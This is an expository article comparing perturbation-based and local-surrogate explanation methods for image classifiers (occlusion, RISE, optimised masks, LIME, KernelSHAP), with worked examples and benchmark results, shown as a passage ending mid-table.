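# How local surrogate and perturbation-based explanations of image classifiers compare

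## Two ways to explain an image classifier from the outside

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list. Suppose a classifier labels a patient's brain scan "tumor", and the doctor who has to act on the label asks which part of the scan led to it. The output does not include that information, but one way to obtain it is to hide parts of the scan, run the classifier again and record how the output changes. Two families of methods do this. Perturbation attributions compute a value for each part of the picture directly from the recorded outputs. Local surrogates fit a simple model to the recorded outputs and report its coefficients.

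Both methods produce an attribution, which is a list of numbers, one for each part of the image, meant to show how much that part influenced a single prediction. Researchers usually display it as a coloured overlay. *BrainFusionNet* (Ahad et al., 2026) shows such overlays for brain scans, with red for regions that raise a class's score and blue for regions that lower it.

In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six neural networks to sort public brain MRI images into four classes (glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumor and no tumor). Each network labelled about 95% of the test images correctly. However, nearly all of the tumor-free images came from a single source collection, so a network could do well partly by recognising how that collection's scans look. Asare also compared attribution maps from several methods, including LIME, with tumor outlines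 drawn by experts. The maps located the tumors poorly. Either the maps misrepresent what the networks rely on, or the networks rely on something other than the tumor. The outlines alone can't show which explanation is right, because they show where the tumor is, not what the classifier uses.

### What goes in, what comes out, and what the user can reach

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. Most of Asare's networks take 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The scans are grey, so Asare used each pixel's grey value for all three colours. Each network returns four raw values called logits, one per class. A standard formula, the softmax, converts logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

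The score is the number that the classifier gives to the class being explained, either a probability or a logit. Attribution in probabilities can make a region look minor when the classifier is very confident. For example, logits of 6, 1, 0 and 0 give the leading class a probability of 0.99. If hiding a region lowers the leading logit to 4, the odds in favour of that class fall from about 86:1 to about 12:1, but the probability only falls to 0.92. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) explains probabilities, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution on the logit.

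With black-box access, a user can submit any image and read the output, but has no other access to the classifier. Many other explanation methods need more, such as gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each input value), the network's weights or its intermediate results, which Petsiuk and colleagues list. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call a method model-agnostic if it treats the classifier as a black box, and give as one advantage that it will also work on classifiers nobody has built yet. The drawback is computing time, because the classifier must do a full run for every altered image. Some methods in the two families use gradients to search for the most revealing mask, so they are not strictly black-box.

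### The procedure both families share

Pihlgren and Främling (2024) divide the explanation procedure into segmenting, sampling, perturbing, predicting and attributing in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. Local surrogate and perturbation-based methods differ only in the attributing step.

Segmenting divides the image into regions, which are groups of pixels that the method hides or shows together. Single pixels make poor units because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so hiding one rarely changes the classifier's output. The simplest regions are grid squares. Superpixels are regions made by an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. One common algorithm, SLIC, starts from several centres, assigns each pixel to the centre nearest in colour and position, recomputes the centres and repeats until they stop moving. The division also limits what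 an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent superpixels can explain that label, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

A mask is a list that marks each region of an image as shown (1) or hidden (0). A grid of seven by seven squares has 49 regions and so 2^49 possible masks, roughly 563 trillion. That is too many to try, so explanation methods use a sample. Hiding one region at a time takes 49 runs of the classifier, plus one on the intact image. Methods that hide random combinations of regions take more runs. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, whereas Asare ran LIME with 300.

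A standard image classifier accepts only a complete grid of numbers, so hidden regions must be replaced with something, called the fill. The fill may be black, grey, the mean colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the region, or new content from an image generator. The fill itself can change the prediction, in addition to any change caused by removing the original information.

Predicting means running the classifier on each masked image and recording the score. The results form a table with one row per mask. Each row has 49 columns of ones and zeros, followed by a column with the score.

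Each method turns this table into one number per region. Occlusion, the simplest perturbation attribution, hides one region at a time and subtracts the new score from the original. RISE averages the scores of the masked images in which a region was visible. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the score from the ones and zeros, and uses each region's weight in that model as its attribution. A rule called the kernel gives masked images closer to the original more influence on the fit. KernelSHAP fits the same kind of model with a different kernel, chosen so that the model's weights approximate Shapley values. A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over all orders of revealing the regions.

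LIME thus perturbs its input, as occlusion does, and many authors, including Pihlgren and Främling, call all of these methods perturbation-based. The narrower term perturbation attribution excludes any method that fits a model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) puts more emphasis on what the methods share. It describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Occlusion, RISE and the image version of LIME all examine the prediction itself and replace hidden regions with preset values. In this scheme, they differ in how they summarise each feature's influence.

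The methods appeared between 2013 and 2018. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013; published at a conference in 2014) slid a grey square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and with the dog's ball still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". LIME followed in 2016, KernelSHAP in 2017 and RISE in 2018. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced KernelSHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which proposed viewing any explanation of a prediction as a model in its own right. The underlying idea is older. Pihlgren and Främling trace it to a 1995 paper that Främling co-wrote and to a 2008 method that altered one input at a time.

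### Three different questions about one prediction

A doctor who asks why an image got its label may want to know which regions change the output when altered, which regions are enough to produce it, or how the network computes it.

Attributions identify regions that change the output, which are not necessarily the regions sufficient to produce it. Suppose a scan shows two separate tumors, either of which alone would lead the classifier to the label "tumor". Hiding one leaves the other in view, so the score barely moves and occlusion assigns both a value near zero. Yet each tumor is a sufficient set, meaning a set of pixels that keeps the classifier's decision when shown alone against a stated fill. Conversely, hiding a region can change the prediction even though that region alone would not produce it.

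Black-box methods have no access to a network's layers and weights, so they can't show how it computes its answer. If two networks return the same outputs for every image, a black-box method run with the same masks and fill gives them the same attribution, even if they work differently inside. Zeiler and Fergus studied a network from both the inside and the outside, and the findings did not always match. In a photograph of a car, the text on the bodywork produced the strongest response in a late layer, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

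Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal analysis, and consider confusion of the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. If the brain scan's score falls when a region is turned grey, that shows how the classifier responds to that particular fill, but it isn't evidence about what caused the patient's illness.

### Testing an attribution by hiding pixels

The terms fidelity and faithfulness both describe the quality of an explanation and are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's predictions match the classifier's on the masked inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues measure the mismatch as a kernel-weighted sum of the squared differences between the two predictions for each masked image. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what changes the classifier's output, and it applies to both families of explanation. The literature does not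 distinguish the terms consistently. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues write "locally faithful" where they mean fidelity near one input.

The usual tests of faithfulness hide or restore pixels in the order of importance given by the attribution. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, a program replaces the most important pixels with a constant value, records the classifier's score, and repeats with the next most important until it has replaced every pixel. It then plots the score against the fraction of pixels removed. If the attribution has found what the classifier uses, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Some papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), call this test pixel-flipping. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so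 a large area under the curve is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues prefer these tests to comparison with human outlines because a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and an attribution that correctly highlights the road would score lower against an outline of the car. They start insertion from a blurred image because an oval patch inserted on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. For deletion, they fill the removed pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can infer the detail missing from small blurred patches from their surroundings.

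"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" reports results for the network ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The deletion areas, where lower is better, were 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding grey window. RISE also did best on insertion. But RISE used 8,000 masks per image and a smoothed grid, while LIME used 1,000 masks and superpixels, so the gap does not show that averaging over masks works better than fitting a surrogate model.

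The choice of fill can also change how attribution methods rank. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked several methods under 40 combinations of fill, region count and network. Hiding the most influential pixels first gave 17 different rankings. Hiding the least influential first, which is equivalent to the insertion test in reverse when the fill is the same throughout, gave 23. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a set-up in which it ranks first.

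Their remedy is symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the area under the score curve when the least influential pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most influential are removed first. An invented example with four regions shows the arithmetic, using the average score in place of the area.

| Regions hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least influential first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
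| Most influential first | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The SRG is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. A random order scores zero on average, and a perfectly reversed ranking would score −0.32.

The subtraction helps because it cancels *R*, the average area when pixels are removed in random order. An attribution can beat *R* by at most *R* when the most influential pixels go first, since the area cannot fall below zero, and by at most 1 − *R* when the least influential go first. A harsh fill that ruins the prediction at once makes *R* small, so the deletion test can barely separate good attributions from bad. Adding the two gains, (*R* − most first) + (least first − *R*), removes *R* from the score. Under SRG, the 40 set-ups produced 7 rankings, and the remaining disagreement was over neighbouring and low-ranked methods. SRG still depends on how the classifier responds to damaged images, and Pihlgren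 and Främling caution that nobody knows whether attributions with higher SRG are more useful to people.

Pihlgren and Främling used SRG to compare attribution steps separately from the rest of the procedure, on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. With thousands of random masks, RISE's averaging scored 25.6%, a plain least-squares version of LIME 25.8% and KernelSHAP's fit 24.0%. Switching to masks that hide as few or as many regions as possible lowered all three to between 17.8% and 18.8%, so how the masks were drawn mattered more than whether the last step averaged or fitted. With only 50 random masks, however, averaging still scored 16.0%, while both fits dropped to 6.8%. A linear model of 49 regions has 50 parameters to determine (49 weights and a constant), so 50 masks leave no extra data to even out the noise.

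## Perturbation attributions: occlusion, random masks and optimised masks

Perturbation attributions turn the recorded scores into one number per region by subtraction, averaging or a search for the best mask, and what the number means depends on the method. For example, suppose a scan has three regions of equal size, A, B and C, and the classifier gives "tumor" the following probabilities when only the listed regions are visible.

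| Regions shown | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Region C makes no difference in any combination, and A matters more than B.

### Occlusion

Occlusion slides a window across the image, replaces the pixels under it with a fill, and records the drop in score at each position. The user chooses the fill, the window size and the stride, which is the number of pixels the window moves between runs. In the example, hiding A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3, so A's value is 0.6. B's value is 0.2 and C's is 0. Each value is the effect of hiding one region while the rest of the image stays visible, so occlusion can miss evidence that appears twice.

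When the stride is smaller than the window, the windows overlap and each pixel has several score drops. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, give the usual formula, which averages them:

attribution of a pixel = average of (score of the intact image − score with the window hidden), over all windows that cover the pixel

With a 16-pixel window and a stride of 8, four windows cover a pixel in the middle of the image. If hiding each one in turn lowers the score by 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the pixel's value is the average, 0.15. Only one window covers a pixel in the corner, so its value depends on a single run.

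A 16-pixel-wide square window moved 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 16) / 8 + 1 = 27 positions along a 224-pixel side. The full map therefore takes 27 × 27 = 729 runs of the classifier, plus one on the intact image. Moving the window one pixel at a time would take 209 × 209 = 43,681 runs, while placing the squares side by side would take 196. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding window 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, which has 441 positions.

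The stride mostly determines the amount of computation, and the window size determines the level of detail. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper about a gradient-based method, includes occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" with windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide. It recommends 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. That size suits one kind of photograph, but a small lesion in a scan could need a much smaller window.

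Occlusion can also give a region a negative value, when hiding it raises the score. *Grad-CAM* interprets such regions as possible evidence for a competing class, but this is not always right. In an aerial image from Klotz and colleagues, covering part of the farmland with a black rectangle raised the probability of "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99, which gives the covered farmland a value of −0.09. With most of the image black, the probability was still 0.38.

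Klotz and colleagues give two reasons for such failures. A black patch can make the image unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output becomes unreliable. The patch can also be smaller than the area that supports the class, which leaves enough farmland in view to keep the score high. They expect the second problem to be milder in ordinary photographs, where the classifier often depends on one distinctive part that the patch can cover. A larger patch helps when the evidence is widespread but makes the map coarser.

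Occlusion is a special case of prediction difference, defined as the prediction with all features minus the prediction with one feature excluded by any method (*Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to photographs and MRI brain scans in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017). Their method, prediction difference analysis, highlights areas that count for or against a class.

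### Random masks: RISE

Occlusion measures the effect of hiding one region while the rest of the image stays intact. RISE hides many regions at once, in random combinations, so it measures each region's effect across thousands of partly hidden versions of the image. Its inputs are the image, the number of masks, the size of a coarse grid and the probability *p* that a grid cell stays visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a 7 by 7 grid and set *p* to one half. For each mask, the program does the following:

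1. It sets each of the 49 cells to 1 or 0 at random.
2. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells so that the mask has no sharp edges.
3. It cuts out a 224 by 224 piece, shifted by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. It multiplies the image by this mask, runs the classifier and records the score.

The grid is coarse because switching individual pixels on and off can make the score jump for reasons unrelated to the picture's content, and it leaves far more possible masks to sample. The random shift keeps the cell borders from always falling in the same place. The blending leaves many pixels partly dimmed.

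RISE then computes each pixel's value from all the masks:

value of a pixel = sum of (score × the pixel's mask value) / (number of masks × *p*)

Dividing by *p* normalises the result. In the three-region example, suppose the program uses each of the eight masks once. The four masks that show A have scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 3.2. Dividing by eight gives 0.4, which is too low because the four masks that hide A add nothing to the sum. Dividing by *p* = 0.5 corrects this and gives 0.8, the average score when A is visible. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C.

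C gets 0.5 even though it has no effect, because RISE gives an irrelevant region the average score over all masks, which is 0.5 here. A RISE value therefore means little alone, and a reader has to compare it with the rest of the same map. Covert and colleagues point out that the formula gives the exact average score with the pixel visible only if the masks consist of ones and zeros. With blended masks, it gives a weighted average in which a mask that half-dims the pixel counts half as much as one that leaves it fully visible.

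Each run of the classifier returns scores for all classes, so one set of masks can explain several of them without further runs. Petsiuk and colleagues use this to examine mistakes. In a photograph of several sheep, the network also predicted "cow", and the RISE map for that class highlighted the one black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "person" a probability of 39%, and most of the evidence for it came from the bird on the left.

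The main weakness of RISE is sampling noise. Part of it arises because RISE divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel instead of the actual number. Suppose RISE draws only four masks in the example, showing A, A and B, all three regions, and C. A is visible in three of them, and their scores sum to 2.5, so the formula gives 2.5 / (4 × 0.5) = 1.25, which is impossible for an average of probabilities. The true average of the three scores is 0.83. With 4,000 masks, the share that shows a given cell typically differs from one half by only 0.8 percentage points, which changes a value of 0.5 by about 0.008. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error.

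The rest of the noise comes from the other regions, which change at random from mask to mask. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across masks, an average over the 2,000 masks that show a region has a standard error of about 0.007. Using 8,000 masks in total reduces the error to about 0.005. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so detecting weak effects takes many runs.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose their mask counts by experiment. Over three repetitions, the deletion area varied by 0.0005 for ResNet50 with 8,000 masks and by 0.0025 for VGG16 with 4,000. The deletion area is averaged over a large set of images, so its variation is a poor measure of the noise in any one map. They also report that some individual maps are noisy, especially when objects differ in size, and their failure cases include maps with speckle across the background.

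Small changes to the image itself can also alter an attribution. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers. It made many noisy copies of each image, computed an attribution for each copy, and checked which pixels were consistently among the most important and which were consistently not. RISE and LRP, a method that passes the score backwards through the network's layers, gave the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. RISE takes a lot of computation in this test because it needs a full set of masks for every noisy copy.

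### Optimised masks

Occlusion and RISE choose their masks without looking at the scores. An optimised mask comes from a search that uses the scores to find a small area with a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two versions of the search. The deletion version looks for the smallest area that destroys the prediction when hidden, and the preservation version for the smallest area that keeps the prediction when shown. With 1 for shown and 0 for hidden, the deletion version minimises

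λ₁ × (area hidden) + λ₂ × (roughness of the mask) + (score of the masked image)

The first term favours small areas. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours simple shapes. The two weights, λ₁ and λ₂, set how much these preferences count against a low score. The preservation version, in its basic form, minimises λ × (area shown) − (score of the masked image). (The paper's own formula for blurring reverses the convention and treats 1 as hidden.)

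The search optimises a 28 by 28 mask, which the program enlarges and smooths before using it to blur parts of the image. At each of 300 steps, it computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the mask values and adjusts them to improve the objective. Fong and Vedaldi contrast their 300 steps with 5,000 samples for LIME, but each step needs a backward pass through the network as well as a forward pass.

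An unconstrained search can find a mask that exploits a quirk of the network. In one test, the mask for a cup formed intricate swirls along the rim. In another, the mask left a pole in place but added sharp, unnatural shapes to the sky, and the network still failed to recognise the image. Such masks lower the score but reveal little about how the classifier treats normal images. The roughness term and the coarse mask make these patterns harder to form. The program also shifts the mask by a few random pixels during the search, so a pattern that works only in one exact position is no use.

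The user can check an optimised mask by editing the image. In a photograph of a truck, a different attribution method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box placed according to the optimised mask lowered the probability sharply.

### Why a fixed area replaced the penalty

The three-region example shows a problem with the weight on area. If we ignore roughness and measure area as a fraction of the scan, the objective is λ₁ × 1/3 plus a score of 0.3 for hiding A alone, and λ₁ × 2/3 plus a score of 0.1 for hiding A and B.

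| Weight λ₁ | Cost of hiding A | Cost of hiding A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | hide A and B |
| 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | hide A only |

The classifier and the scan are the same in both rows, yet the explanation changes. Neither weight is correct, because a fraction of an image and a probability have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, make this objection to the earlier objective and replace the penalty with a fixed area. For a chosen area *a*, their search solves

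best mask for area *a* = the smooth mask that shows a fraction *a* of the image and gives the highest score

The user then sets a threshold, such as the score of the intact image, and repeats the search for several areas. *a** is the smallest area whose best mask reaches the threshold. In the example, the best mask for one third of the scan shows A and scores 0.7, and the best for two thirds shows A and B and scores 0.9, so *a** is two thirds at a threshold of 0.9 and one third at 0.6. The threshold still affects the answer, but unlike λ₁ it is easy to interpret. A deletion version instead hides a fraction *a* of the image and looks for the lowest score.

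To enforce the area, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values and penalise any mismatch with the ideal list for that area, which is zeros followed by the right number of ones. They make the penalty's weight as large as the computation allows, so the area is nearly fixed and the weight hardly affects which mask is chosen. They build each mask from smooth, flat-topped bumps, so they do not need a roughness penalty.

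The search takes a lot of computation. Fong and colleagues run 1,600 steps for each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, for a total of 9,600 forward and backward passes per image. The results show the user how the score grows with the visible area. For a photograph of a porcupine, showing only the best 15% of the image gave a higher score than showing all of it, and hiding about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring the whole image. For 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the area grew towards *a**.

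Fong and colleagues also compared methods by checking whether the highest point of each map fell inside the named object. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with ResNet50, extremal perturbations succeeded in 88.9% of cases, RISE in 86.4% and Grad-CAM in 90.4%. The differences are small, and parts of the image outside the object may also be useful for classification.

By definition, no smooth mask smaller than *a** reaches the threshold, but in practice this holds only if the search found the best mask for each area. A gradient search can stop at a mask that is better only than its close neighbours, and testing just six areas leaves wide gaps between sizes. If a mask showing 20% of the image reaches the threshold, then 20% is enough with that fill, but a suitable 10% mask may still exist even if the search at that size fails.

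### Recent searches over regions

Recent methods search over sets of regions and need only the classifier's output. The basic version, greedy search, starts with everything hidden, tries revealing each region in turn, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats with the regions that remain. This ranks all the regions. Each step tries every remaining region, so the number of classifier runs grows with the square of the number of regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, count about 4,080 runs per image for 64 superpixels.

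Greedy search can go wrong at the first step. Suppose one region scores 0.3 alone, and two others score 0.1 each but 0.9 together. Greedy search picks the 0.3 region and then can't find the best pair, which doesn't include it. Gu and colleagues offer two ways to choose a better starting set.

The first, TRACE, looks for the best set of exactly *k* regions. It draws many such sets at random, scores them and keeps the best ones. Regions that appear often in those sets are more likely to be drawn in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, TRACE returns the highest-scoring set it has found. The second, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into larger groups, scores the groups alone and in pairs, and starts from the best candidate. Either set can serve as the first part of a greedy ranking. The table gives results for two networks on ImageNet test images from the split that the paper calls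 "Correct". CLIP RN101 was trained to match images with text.

| Network | Search | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |
| ResNet-101 | greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

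The better start improved insertion and saved some runs, but made deletion worse on both networks. CoPAIR did better than TRACE on CLIP RN101, with an insertion area of 0.704, but slightly worse than plain greedy search on ResNet-101. The difference between insertion and deletion fits the search objective, which in these experiments is to maximise the score of the visible regions. This is almost exactly what the insertion test measures, and it doesn't include the effect of removing those regions. A high insertion score is therefore weaker evidence for a searched ranking than for RISE or occlusion, which don't optimise it.

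Gu and colleagues also used the sets from TRACE without ranking the remaining regions. They took questions about images that two models had answered wrongly, and showed each model only the selected regions. This corrected 255 of 270 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The best of the older methods they tested corrected 196 and 211 respectively. The results show that a small set of regions can often produce the right answer, but a search for the set that most favours an answer will sometimes find one the model would not normally rely on. TRACE also requires the user to choose *k* in advance, and its result varies somewhat between runs.

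*DECAF* (You, 2026) also reveals images in steps, but it compares two versions of an image, such as the original and a copy with a different background. Both versions start from the same uninformative state. The program reveals them in matching steps and records the difference between their scores at each step. The final difference gives the direction of the effect. Earlier differences in the same direction count as evidence, and those in the opposite direction count as contradiction. If the final difference is close to zero, all the earlier differences count as fragility.

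For example, differences of 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 over four equally weighted steps give an evidence value of 0.8 / 4 = 0.20 and a contradiction value of 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. Occlusion would report only the last difference, 0.4. A test of the method used 72 models on photographs with altered backgrounds, and compared cases where the total response was nearly the same but the models behaved differently. The largest of the three values matched the observed behaviour in 96.4% of cases. The size of the response alone matched it in 35.0%, about the rate expected from guessing among three options.

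The comparison takes 18 runs per image, against 49 for occlusion and 256 for RISE in the same experiments. But those 18 runs measure only one change, the background, while occlusion's 49 cover a grid of regions. The result also depends on how the program reveals the image. In You's experiments, changing only the reveal method raised the total response by nearly 80% and more than quadrupled fragility, but barely changed evidence.

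## Local surrogates: LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the scores of the masked images:

predicted score = constant + the coefficients of all visible regions added together

The classifier's scores for the scan with regions A, B and C fit this form exactly, with a constant of 0.1 and coefficients of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. When A and B are visible, for example, the prediction is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is the classifier's own score. For most classifiers, no set of coefficients matches the score of every masked image, so the result depends on which masks the program tries and how much weight each one gets.

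### LIME step by step

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe LIME's default procedure for images. The program does the following:

1. It divides the image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with three colour values and two position values, and groups points that lie close together. ImageNet photographs yield about 60 superpixels on average.
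2. It makes 1,000 random masks. Each superpixel has a probability of 1/2 of being hidden, whatever happens to the others.
3. It fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's mean colour.
4. It runs the classifier on every masked image and records the score.
5. It gives each masked image a weight, using the kernel.
6. It fits the linear model by weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
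7. It highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The kernel's formula is

weight = exp(−distance² / (2 × bandwidth²))

The distance is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask that shows everything. For lists of ones and zeros, this equals 1 − √(fraction of superpixels visible), so the weight depends only on how many superpixels the mask hides. The default bandwidth is 0.25, which gives these weights:

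| Share of superpixels hidden | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

The regression then chooses the constant and the coefficients that minimise

sum over all masks of weight × (score − predicted score)² + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

The penalty weight λ is 1 by default. With 1,000 masks it shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%, so Garreau and Mardaoui leave it out of their analysis.

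LIME's coefficients mostly describe how the classifier responds to images that are about half hidden, although the word "local" in its name suggests that the fit concentrates on images close to the original. With 60 superpixels, about 95% of the masks hide between 23 and 37 of them, and the chance that a mask hides six or fewer is about one in 20 billion. The kernel can only reweight the sampled images, and the weight just falls from 0.69 at 23 hidden superpixels to 0.31 at 37.

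### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP fits the same linear model without the penalty, and uses a kernel that Lundberg and Lee derived from Shapley values. For an image with *d* regions, a mask that shows *s* of them has the weight

weight = (*d* − 1) / (number of masks that show exactly *s* regions × *s* × (*d* − *s*))

When *s* is 0 or *d*, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. The program therefore requires the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on the fully hidden image and on the intact one, which LIME does not. The surrogate's constant is then the score of the fully hidden image, and its coefficients add up to the difference between the two scores. In the three-region scan, 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 equals 0.9 − 0.1.

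The rest of the weight goes mainly to masks that show very few regions or nearly all of them. In a grid of 49 regions, the 98 masks that show only one region or hide only one carry about 23% of the remaining weight, although they are a tiny fraction of all possible masks. LIME's sampling would almost never produce one of them.

If KernelSHAP tried every mask, its coefficients would be the exact Shapley values. With only a sample of masks, they are estimates, but they still add up to the correct total because KernelSHAP forces them to. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual coefficients are accurate.

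### What LIME converges to

LIME uses random masks, so two runs on the same image give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients converge to a fixed limit as the number of masks grows, provided the score is bounded, as a probability is.

The limit is linear in the model, so if one classifier's score is the sum of two others' scores, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs, given the same superpixels and fill. For example, if a hospital averages the probabilities from five networks, the LIME explanation of the average is the average of the five explanations.

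The general formula for the limit is complicated, but a very wide kernel, which weights all masks equally, reduces it to

coefficient = 2 × (average score when the region is visible − average score over all masks)

For region A in the scan, this gives 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. The first average, 0.8, is A's RISE value, so in this case LIME subtracts the baseline that RISE leaves in and doubles the result. The default kernel is narrower, but with many superpixels it has nearly the same effect as a wide one. With 60 superpixels, hiding 31 instead of 30 lowers the weight only from 0.50 to 0.48, so hiding any particular superpixel barely changes a mask's weight.

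Garreau and Mardaoui also calculate a number of masks that is enough to bring the coefficients within a chosen distance of the limit. This number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and includes the factor e^(4/bandwidth²), which at the default bandwidth is e^64, or about 6 × 10^27. For 60 superpixels, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives around 10^43 classifier runs, ignoring numerical constants. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME may need far fewer masks, but the number is too large to help in choosing a sample size. In a small test on a handwritten digit, five runs of 1,000 masks each gave coefficients close to the predicted limit.

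The limit also has a simple form for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

coefficient of a superpixel = sum over its pixels of pixel weight × (pixel value − fill value)

The fill affects the coefficients here, but the bandwidth does not. A superpixel whose pixels resemble the fill gets a coefficient near zero, even if the classifier gives those pixels large weights.

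Neural networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated them with a linear model based on the average gradient along a path between the original image and the filled one. The formula for this approximation gives the sum of the superpixel's integrated gradients, the attributions from a separate, gradient-based method. They compared LIME's top five superpixels with the approximation's top five using the Jaccard index (the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either). Two lists of five that share three superpixels have an index of 3/7, or 0.43.

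On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the index averaged 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random choice. For small networks and small images, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The approximation needs 20 gradient computations instead of 1,000 classifier runs. It fails for models whose output changes in steps, such as random forests, because their gradient is zero everywhere.

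### Evidence spread over several superpixels

Garreau and Mardaoui also apply their formula to an artificial classifier that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the fill is black and the shape extends over *p* superpixels, so the classifier returns 1 only when all *p* are visible. A random mask shows all of them with probability 1/2^*p*. Among the masks that show one particular superpixel of the *p*, the probability is 1/2^(*p*−1). With a wide kernel, the coefficients are:

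- for *p* = 1, 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1
- for *p* = 2, 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2 each
- for *p* = 3, 2 × (1/4 − 1/8) = 1/4 each

In general, when the shape spans *p* superpixels, LIME gives each of them a coefficient of 1/2^(*p*−1) and all the others zero. KernelSHAP divides the full score equally among the *p* superpixels, because they play identical roles and the coefficients must add up to 1. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in the score that LIME's linear model accounts for when all masks are weighted equally.

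| Superpixels needed | LIME, each | LIME, total | KernelSHAP, each | LIME's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.43 |

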